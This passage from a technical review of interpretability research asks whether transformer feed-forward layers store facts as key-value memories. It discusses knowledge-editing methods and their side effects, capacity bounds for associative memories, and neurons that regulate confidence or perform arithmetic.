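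ROME's average success score was over 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, they obtained similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods, and when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, and that an edit to one layer can override what others contribute.

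Successful edits aren't unique to feed-forward layers either. Mamba, a recurrent language model, has no separate feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to three matrices in each of Mamba's blocks and achieved high scores with all three across a range of early and middle layers. Location still mattered to some extent. For example, edits to one matrix generalised poorly in early layers, while edits to the other two generalised poorly in late layers.

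ROME's success shows that a subject's key is similar enough across prompts for one stored vector to work in all of them, and different enough from the keys of similar subjects that the edit leaves most of those subjects unaffected. A memory indexed by subject would need both properties, and the algebra doesn't guarantee either.

### Failures the memory model predicts

*TANSAR* (2026) points out that in linear associative memories in general, similarity between keys allows an edit to work for paraphrases but also causes cross-talk. In the two-pair memory, suppose preceding text shifts the first key from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.3). An update along k would still deliver 95% of the change, but the update along C⁻¹k delivers only 72.5%. The correction that protects the second key also makes the edit more sensitive to shifts towards that key.

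Averaging over preceding texts seems to solve most of this problem in GPT-2 XL. Without the added texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1, and using more or longer texts made almost no difference.

The leakage formula also predicts that larger changes do more damage, since every side effect is proportional to v − Wk. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a small transformer trained on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in rings. The model's internal vectors reproduced the rings, and a single ROME edit could distort the arrangement of many entities besides the one it targeted. Moving an entity further along its ring caused more distortion. Llama and Mamba models showed similar effects after edits to facts about days of the week. Cross-talk would explain why the damage grows with distance if entities further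 apart need values that differ more, but later layers may also amplify the damage in ways the formula doesn't cover.

The unintended effects of edits accumulate when edits are made in successive batches. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared their method with existing ones by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B.

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
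|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

After edits with ROME and MEMIT, the model chose between the true and false answers for similar subjects at about chance level. But the damage depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT still scored 98.6 on the original prompts after 2,000 edits.

### Protecting the old keys

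AlphaEdit is a direct response to cross-talk. MEMIT weighs errors on old pairs against errors on new ones, whereas AlphaEdit allows only updates that should have no effect on the old keys at all. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P that removes every direction the old keys occupy. If K₀ contains the old keys, then PK₀ = 0, so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the old outputs stay the same however large Δ is. AlphaEdit then needs no penalty for errors on old pairs. It keeps a penalty on the size of the update and one on changes to earlier edits.

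In the two-pair memory, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) leaves AlphaEdit only the direction (0.8, −0.6). The first key has a component of 0.8 along this direction, so to change the first value by (1, 0), AlphaEdit adds (0.8, −0.6)/0.8 = (1, −0.75) to the first row, as ROME does. The two methods differ when there are more keys. With two independent old keys to protect in two dimensions, no direction would remain and AlphaEdit could not make any edit.

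For AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues estimate the occupied directions from the keys of 100,000 facts, while a key in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 dimensions. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so they treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The guarantee that an edit preserves old outputs is therefore only approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit disturbs these outputs in LLaMA3-8B and found that the disturbance grows with the number of edits and is often larger than MEMIT's. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection can also weaken the edit itself, especially when the new key lies largely in directions that existing keys use heavily.

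Protecting earlier edits is easier than protecting everything the model knew before. *ManiEdit* (2026) keeps each update nearly orthogonal to the keys of all previous edits. In its test on Qwen2.5-7B, 500 edits produced 1,427 keys in a space of 18,944 dimensions, leaving most of the space free for later updates. The constraint substantially reduced interference between edits.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, the score on the original prompts was between 48 and 50 in all four models they tested. They suggest that the free directions may have run out. But GPT-J was back at 97.8 after 10,000 edits, and accumulating cross-talk can't explain a recovery. The recovery could be due to an error in the evaluation, a possibility they leave open.

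The decline on general tests is easier to interpret. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. The model's text was often incoherent after only 2,000 edits, although Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

### Failures that are not cross-talk

Edits also damage other facts about the same subject, far more than they damage facts about other subjects. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, used MEMIT to insert false facts into three recent models, then measured how often the models preferred the inserted answer to the correct one on questions about something else.

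| Model | Same subject, different relation: before | After | Different subject, same relation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

Cross-talk between subjects can account for the modest increases in the last column. The much larger increases occur because questions about the same subject retrieve the same key. The memory correctly returns the new value, but that value promotes the new answer whatever the question is.

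These results are evidence against treating each key-value pair as one fact. Fang and colleagues describe the key as representing a subject and relation together, such as the Space Needle and its location, and the value as representing the answer. If that were right, a question about the Space Needle's architect would have a different key, and the edit would have little effect on the answer. The results fit better with a memory that returns various information about a subject, from which later layers select what is relevant to the prompt.

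Part of the problem is how editing methods find the value vector. Most use the learning rate of 0.5 from ROME. Ye and colleagues found that this rate pushes the vector far outside the range the model normally produces. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced the unwanted answers more than a method with several constraints designed for that purpose did.

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) restricts both the key and the value. To reduce cross-talk between subjects, it computes the keys of 10,000 names and removes from the edited key the directions that dominate across all of them, which may represent properties such as being a proper noun. For the value, SUIT changes the residual stream in only two directions, one supporting the new answer and one supporting the old, and swaps their strengths. If the vector has a strength of 5 for the old answer and 1 for the new one, SUIT adds 4 in the new direction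 and subtracts 4 in the old one. On LLaMA3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, SUIT preserved other facts much better than AlphaEdit without making the edits less successful.

Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it gives for Seattle, so altering both takes two edits. This is consistent with the memory model, because "Seattle" produces a different key. The key-value memory networks of 2016 had to store reversed facts separately for the same reason.

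Questions that combine an edited fact with another fact are a similar case. Suppose an edit has changed the Space Needle's location to Paris, and someone asks which river flows through its city. The answer takes two lookups, one for the tower and one for Paris. Earlier studies mostly required the model to complete a sentence with the final answer right away, and edited models usually failed. Ye and colleagues asked such questions in an ordinary chat. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for answers consistent with the new fact, compared with 6.4 before editing. It reasoned step by step in 81% of the correct answers they examined, so it could write down the result of the first lookup and use it for the second.

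The linear model may be wrong for Gemma 2. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, the 2-billion-parameter version preferred the new answer on only 45% of the original prompts, compared with 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. Both models have gated layers, so gating isn't the reason. Suresh and Hariharan point to the normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies to the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The second matrix is still linear, but the normalisation rescales its whole output, so the change that reaches the residual stream differs from the one the edit made.

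The same study reports a failure in Phi-3, which stores its gate and linear input matrices as a single matrix. This only rearranges the weights and doesn't change the hidden activations. Phi-3 preferred the false answers on 46% of prompts before any editing, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models, so the test probably wasn't working properly.

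## How many associations a feed-forward layer can hold

A language model only has to score the right token above every other, and a matrix can hold far more key-value pairs under this requirement than if it had to return each value exactly. If the keys have d dimensions, a matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for at most d keys, which would leave little room for facts. Capacity can also be used to test the per-neuron reading, because a layer that reserved one neuron for each fact would hold much less than trained models do.

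### Storing a fact as the highest score

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) define storage in this weaker sense in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Each input x has a random key vector e_x, and each possible answer y has a random vector u_y. A memory F stores the pair (x, y) if y's score, u_y · F(e_x), is higher than that of every other answer. The vectors are fixed, so only F can change.

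Suppose a d × d matrix F is the sum of the outer products of n pairs. The right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer's score is cross-talk with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about √n/d. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the highest of the wrong scores is typically about 0.4, so the right answer still scores highest even though there are ten times as many pairs as dimensions. The output vector is a poor copy of the stored value, because by Anderson's formula the noise has ten times the value's power. Hopfield networks, which have to reproduce whole patterns, can hold only about 0.14d of them.

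Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for large matrices, some d × d matrix can store all n pairs if d² is greater than 2n ln n, and none can if it is smaller. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,000 pairs. A plain sum of outer products needs d² greater than 8n ln n, so a matrix of the same size built that way holds only about 13,000.

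*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derived the same limit for a simplified version of the problem and explained why the plain sum of outer products does worse. In the sum, the right answers' scores vary as much as the wrong ones', so a few right answers score below a wrong one by chance. The best matrix puts nearly all the right scores just above the highest wrong ones. Barnfield and colleagues reached the limit by starting from a sum of outer products and adding corrections for the few pairs it got wrong or nearly wrong.

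The limit includes a logarithm because the right answer has to outscore its strongest competitor. If a later layer can choose from a shortlist, the matrix can hold more. For d = 1,000, a formula from Barnfield and colleagues gives about 123,000 pairs if the right answer only has to rank in the top 1% for nearly every key.

### The fewest parameters that could work

A counting argument limits every possible design. If a model has W parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bW) different settings. With F inputs and M possible answers for each, there are M^F different lists of facts, and each list needs its own setting. Therefore

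2^(bW) ≥ M^F, or W ≥ F log₂M / b

A million arbitrary facts with 50,000 possible answers each contain about 15.6 million bits, so storing them takes at least about a million 16-bit parameters. The best linear memory comes reasonably close to this kind of bound. At its limit, a d × d matrix stores n associations with n log₂n ≈ 0.72d², or about 0.72 bits per parameter.

### From one matrix to a whole layer

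Nichani and colleagues prove that a d × d matrix can store about d² associations if no two inputs share an answer, and that a feed-forward layer with m neurons can store about md. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is 2md for the layer. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, md is 4.2 million, while each layer has only 4,096 neurons.

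The proof for the feed-forward layer starts by drawing the first-layer rows wᵢ at random. It then gives each neuron the value

vᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ h_k(wᵢ · eₓ) u_f(x)

where f(x) is the right answer for x, h_k is a particular polynomial of degree k (a Hermite polynomial), and the sum runs over all the facts. In a wide layer, the randomness of the rows averages out, and the output for an input z is approximately

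FF(e_z) ≈ Σₓ (e_z · eₓ)^k u_f(x)

This is a sum of outer products with one improvement, which is that the layer raises the overlaps between keys to the power k. Random keys with 1,024 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, and squaring reduces this to 0.001, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. (For technical reasons, the full proof uses a neural tangent kernel instead of purely random features.)

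In this sketch, no first-layer row detects a recognisable pattern, and every value vector mixes all the answers, so every neuron helps store every fact. The per-layer reading describes such a layer well, but inspecting its neurons one by one would not reveal the facts it stores.

The logarithmic factors are large enough to matter. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares the proven parameter counts, given here for F facts with F possible answers and without constant factors.

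| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | F log F |
| As many neurons as facts | dF |
| Nichani and colleagues | F log¹²F |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² |

For a million facts, log F is about 14, but its twelfth power is about 5 × 10¹³. At any realistic size, the guarantee from Nichani and colleagues is therefore worse than that of a design with as many neurons as facts. In their experiments, however, the number of associations that trained layers stored grew roughly in proportion to md.

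Dugan and colleagues removed most of the excess by storing a short code for each answer. The neurons map a key to a code whose length grows only as log F, and a fixed random matrix expands the code into a vector that selects the right answer. The number ρ measures how easy the answers are to tell apart.

### The same facts could be in attention

Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. In one solution, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to "Paris". In another, which has no feed-forward layer, attention maps "France" to a mixture of all the answers about France, and "capital" to a mixture of all capitals. Paris is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues found similar addition in Pythia.

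Either solution works if the part that stores the facts has enough parameters. In an experiment with 1,024 facts, models could make up for having fewer feed-forward parameters by having more attention parameters, although attention always needed enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation. The capacity theorems therefore show that feed-forward layers can store a model's facts, but they give no reason to expect the facts to be there rather than in attention.

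### Margins and noisy queries

A stored fact is of little use if a small change in the query makes another answer win. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, therefore studied the decoding margin, the gap between the right answer's score and a competitor's. For fact i and competitor j, they split it into two parts:

signal: (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vᵢ K(kᵢ, kᵢ)

cross-talk: Σₜ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ), summing over all facts t other than i

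Here K(kₜ, kᵢ) measures how strongly the query kᵢ retrieves the value stored under kₜ. For a memory built as a sum of outer products, K is the dot product. In the earlier memory with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first fact has a signal of 1 and cross-talk of −0.6, so its margin is 0.4.

Garcia and colleagues built a bilinear layer with random gate and linear vectors, for which K is approximately the squared dot product. Squaring reduces the cross-talk in the example to −0.36 and raises the margin to 0.64. For evenly spread random keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin in the layer is at least

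1 − C√(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. The margin is positive once md exceeds a multiple of F log F, which matches the growth rate of the lower bound if one counts parameters.

Real embeddings are clustered, which increases the cross-talk in three ways. Keys may overlap, values may overlap, and the facts that a query activates by mistake may be the ones with the most confusable answers. Each effect multiplies the cross-talk by a penalty, and doubling any one penalty quadruples the number of parameters the layer needs.

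Dugan and colleagues found that their measure ρ predicted how large a layer must be to store a fixed number of facts (R² above 0.97), both for their own design and for layers trained by gradient descent. Rescaling the values so that they spread more evenly reduced the number of parameters needed by a factor of up to 32. But a transformer then retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts, because the rescaled layers were more sensitive to small changes in their input. The classical matrix memory has the same trade-off between storing facts in fewer parameters and retrieving them reliably.

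A transformer can't avoid small errors in the query, because attention mixes in some information from irrelevant tokens. If the query in the two-pair example shifts from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.3), the margin of the plain matrix falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained layers of increasing width into a transformer whose attention had already learned to find a key among irrelevant tokens. The layers stored all 2,048 facts as soon as the smallest margin was positive, but the transformer answered reliably only when the margins were larger. The error in the queries also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens.

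To store the same number of facts, the design of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best design of Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the keys and values instead of drawing them at random. Inside a transformer, it needed 15 to 63 times as many. Gradient descent produced layers 6 to 10 times smaller than the best of these designs. The mathematics therefore explains how capacity grows with size, but doesn't fully explain how trained layers store facts so compactly.

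### Replacing a whole layer

If one layer holds all of a model's facts, replacing that layer can change them. Dugan and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer, and Garcia and colleagues repeated it with 16,384 facts about which author wrote which book. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen feed-forward layer that already stored the facts. To change the author of some books, they trained a new feed-forward layer on the complete revised list and replaced only the old feed-forward layer with it.

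The table shows accuracy after 1,638 facts, or 10% of the total, were changed. The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Method | Changed facts | Paraphrases | Unchanged facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layer | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

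Replacing the layer raised perplexity on the rest of the text by only 2%. The comparison is uneven, however, because the new layer learned all 16,384 facts from scratch, and nobody has a complete list of what a layer in a real language model stores. The researchers also designed the transformer for this purpose, with no residual connections around attention or the feed-forward layer and a small separate module to handle the wording of the sentences. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a general way of querying a memory that doesn't depend on the memory's contents, but not that ordinary transformers learn to do so.

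When Garcia and colleagues trained a replacement layer only to rank the right author first, it answered every question correctly by itself, but the transformer that used it was right only about 90% of the time. They solved this by training the layer to reproduce each author's vector.

### Any layer is a memory of almost any inputs

*MLPs are Hebbians* takes its title from a theorem that every feed-forward layer is exactly a Hebbian memory, once one corrects for the overlaps between its hidden activations. A Hebbian memory adds up outer products, as Anderson's did. The theorem seems to strongly support the memory interpretation.

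Let φ(x) be the vector of hidden activations for an input x and B the second matrix, so the layer's output is Bφ(x). Choose any inputs x₁, …, x_F, let yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ) be the layer's own outputs for them, and let C be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. The memory that stores these pairs returns, for a query z,

H(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀC⁻¹φ(z)

= B [(1/F) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ] C⁻¹φ(z) = BCC⁻¹φ(z) = Bφ(z)

The proof requires only that C has an inverse, which it does if the hidden activations for the chosen inputs span the whole space. The inputs need not come from the training data. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, 4,096 sentences from a cookery book would work if their hidden activations were linearly independent. The layer would then be exactly a memory of those sentences, even if the model had been trained on encyclopedia articles. The theorem also holds for a layer with random weights.

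The theorem therefore can't be used to find out which facts a layer learned, because the person applying it chooses the keys, and the values are whatever makes the equation true for that layer. Irie and colleagues' result is more specific because its keys are the actual training inputs. Garcia and colleagues use their theorem mainly as a guide to design. If every layer is a Hebbian memory of some kind, building a good one means choosing hidden activations that keep cross-talk low.

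### What one neuron per fact would cost

Researchers can measure a model's capacity by training it on information that it can't infer from anything else. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses made-up biographies with randomly chosen attributes. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits, and the model's remaining loss on them shows how many bits it has learned.

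Measured capacity depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random data and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. In all these studies, capacity still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

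A design with one neuron per fact can't come close to these figures. With d = 1,024, an ungated neuron has 2,048 parameters. If it stored a single fact with 50,000 possible answers, it would hold 15.6 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter. Even a neuron that stored one person's whole biography would hold only 47.6 bits, or 0.02 per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a neuron's share is 4,096 bits, enough for 86 biographies. The gap widens in larger models because a neuron's parameter count grows with d.

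Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, used a design of this kind, with three neurons for each subject-answer pair. They chose it to simplify their analysis, and they note that a memory with overlapping embeddings would need far fewer parameters.

The measurements cover whole models, so they would be compatible with one neuron per fact if attention stored almost everything. That seems unlikely, because feed-forward layers have most of the parameters. The argument also concerns models that are close to full. It rules out one neuron per fact as the general method of storage, but a model with unused capacity could still dedicate neurons to a few famous people, as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B suggest, and spread most of its knowledge across many neurons.

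### Random facts and one-layer models

The theorems assume unrelated facts, but real facts have regularities. Someone who knows that a town is in Norway can guess its language and currency, so a model can store such facts in fewer bits than the counting argument requires for arbitrary ones. However, learning real facts can be harder than storing synthetic ones, because many appear rarely in the training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising the whole Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

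One-layer models also omit much of the processing involved in recalling a fact. In these models, each book and author is a single token with a fixed vector, whereas Pythia needs several layers to combine the parts of an athlete's name before it can retrieve the athlete's sport. Garcia and colleagues leave questions that require two lookups in a row to future work on deeper models.

They checked whether their results hold for vectors from a real language model. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the middle feed-forward layer of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text, and used these as keys and values for a new layer they designed. The margins followed the predicted curve for up to 128 pairs, and the number of parameters needed for up to 16,384 pairs grew at about the predicted rate. The vectors in a real model are evidently spread out enough for this kind of storage. But the "facts" were just the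 outputs of Qwen's layer for each token, and the layer that stored them was not Qwen's own, so it remains unknown whether Qwen stores anything this way.

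## Feed-forward computations that are not retrieval

Since the key-value formula fits every two-layer network, only the empirical claim can fail, that keys match recognisable patterns and values supply content that goes with them. Three kinds of observation would count against it:

- Nobody can describe what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common. This is the weakest evidence, because a better search might find a pattern.
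- A neuron has an effect that the content of its value vector doesn't explain. If the value is stored content, the tokens or features it promotes should show what the neuron contributes.
- The output depends on the exact sizes of the coefficients. A lookup should give much the same answer whenever the right keys match, whereas in a calculation coefficients of 2 and 3 lead to different answers.

Even one neuron can calculate in this sense. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so a neuron can produce the maximum by adding ReLU(b − a) to a. If a is 3, the neuron's coefficient is 2 when b is 5 and 6 when b is 9. The neuron has a clear trigger, since it activates only when b is larger than a, but it writes the same vector each time, scaled by the coefficient that determines the answer.

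### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small have unusually long value vectors that hardly favour any token over another. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they had no effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these neurons act through the normalisation step just before the unembedding.

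Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens and its final vector is (4, 3, 0). The first two numbers are the tokens' scores, and the unembedding ignores the third. If normalisation rescales every vector to length 5, this one doesn't change because it already has that length, and the first token has a probability of 73%. A neuron that adds (0, 0, 12) lengthens the vector to 13, so normalisation shrinks the scores to 1.5 and 1.2. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the first token's probability falls to 60%, making the model less confident.

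Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response drops almost to zero for about the last dozen. Some feed-forward neurons, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively into these directions.

One test of the mechanism replaces a neuron's coefficient with its average and measures the change in loss, first with the normalisation factor free to vary and then with it held fixed. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of that change, and in some cases nearly all of it. Entropy neurons also exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models keep nearly the same ones through post-training.

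An independent experiment supports this explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 Medium with a fixed scaling and briefly retrained the model. After this, setting its three strongest entropy neurons to their average values no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons is only part of the reason. Retraining with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons, but didn't disable them.

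At least one entropy neuron has a recognisable trigger, which is repeated text. When a passage occurs a second time, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident in its predictions and this neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron's activity at the level of the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron therefore fits the conjecture by Geva and colleagues that keys detect patterns, but not their conjecture that values represent the tokens that tend to follow those patterns, so a list of its value's top tokens would be misleading.

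Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower every token's score according to how common the token is. One in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, which brings the predictions closer to real token frequencies because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The value of such a neuron is readable, but it corrects scores across the whole vocabulary rather than encoding a continuation of a particular text.

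### Adding on a circle

The clearest cases of calculation come from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one block and 512 feed-forward neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to answer nearly all the others by the following method:

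1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The network does this for five values of k.
2. Attention and the feed-forward layer combine the two numbers into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

One circle would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. Adding the scores from all five circles with equal weights gives 5 for the correct answer and about 1.4 for the one that is off by 8.

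For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in activity. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

The same network memorised the training pairs during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, and it didn't answer new pairs reliably until after about 10,000. The key-value formula described the feed-forward layer equally well at both stages, so the change is visible only in the network's answers to new pairs and the structure of its weights. In these experiments, the change required a penalty on large weights or some other form of regularisation.

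Nanda and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons produce the sines and cosines of a + b. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it for a variant with fixed attention and a clock of 59 hours. Each neuron's activity is a wave with its own phase φ, cut off below zero by ReLU. Its value is a wave over the possible answers, with phase 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

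∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), where s = w(a + b)/2

and φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve. In the main model, the sum differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. The pattern was less tidy in some of the 150 other models they trained, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

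Unlike a lookup, this layer depends on the exact magnitudes of its coefficients. If every active neuron had the same coefficient, the positive and negative parts of the second wave would cancel and the integral would be zero for every answer c, so knowing which keys matched would not identify the answer. Small language models seem less sensitive to magnitudes. Ge and colleagues held the high gate outputs of a SwiGLU model constant and did only modest damage, although the linear scores could still vary.

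### Arithmetic in language models

Ordinary arithmetic in language models is harder to classify. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four models, including Llama-3-8B, prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the upper half of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its value vector promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, particular digits or an operand within a certain range.

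No such neuron determines the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, another the numbers from 130 to 165, and a third all numbers that end in 8. The only number that all three promote is 158.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. A pattern had to match only 60% of a neuron's strongest inputs, so it may leave much of the neuron's activity unexplained. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and usually had less effect on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of them. However, the matching neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the problems it got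 wrong.

One can reasonably call this lookup, because most of the neurons have a describable trigger and many have a value that promotes suitable answers, or computation, because no neuron has an entry for 226 − 68. The model uses a different combination of the same few thousand neurons for each of the roughly half a million subtractions with operands below 1,000 and a non-negative result. Nikankin and colleagues take a middle position, that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many memorised rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Some of these rules resemble the periodic functions in the modular addition networks. For example, the pattern for "is even" repeats every two numbers.

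If the neurons hold general rules, they should also respond when the same problem appears in another form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in three Llama-3 models, using problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The form affected the models' accuracy. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 97% of multiplications written as code, 75% written in symbols and 65% written as word problems. Yet the most important neurons for the three forms overlapped, and keeping only the shared ones in the upper layers was nearly enough for addition and subtraction.

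The study then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The study concludes that the failures come from different activity in a shared set of neurons. But the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already being formed, so copying them may just transfer the answer to the failed run. In that case, the result would show that the model can use the answer from the same neurons whatever the form of the problem, but not that the original error arose in those neurons.

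The neurons' roles were less stable than their importance. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same classification in all three forms. The share ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance. The triggers of these neurons are therefore not entirely fixed numerical patterns, although the simplest version of the lookup account would require them to be.

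### Separate neurons for sums and maxima

Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, use a small model to argue that feed-forward layers are both memories and a "dynamic computational engine". The model had to apply different operations, such as a sum or a maximum, depending on the input. Attention alone could not do this, but a model with a nonlinear feed-forward layer could. Separate groups of neurons handled the two operations, and switching off either group impaired its operation but not the other.

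The experiment is good evidence of specialisation, but specialisation doesn't distinguish computation from memory. A layer that stored the answers to sums in some neurons and the answers to maxima in others would produce the same result. A description of how the neurons compute the maximum of two numbers would be stronger evidence of computation. Yip and colleagues provided such a description for modular addition.

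Rahman and colleagues also found neurons in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, that specialised in categories such as nouns and verbs, but this result fits pattern detection at least as well as calculation. Experiments with small models on artificial tasks prove that feed-forward layers can learn to calculate. They are weak evidence of how much of a language model's feed-forward capacity is used for calculation, because such tasks have a compact rule to find and few or no arbitrary facts to store.

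### Memories that calculate

A defender of the memory interpretation can reply that a memory also calculates when it blends its entries. Suppose a memory stores the value 0 under the key 0 and the value 20 under the key 10, and a query matches each key more strongly the closer it is. The query 4 matches the first key with a weight of 0.6 and the second with 0.4, so the memory returns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is twice the query, even though it has no entry for 4. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats feed-forward layers as memories of this general kind, with ReLU determining how strongly each key matches.

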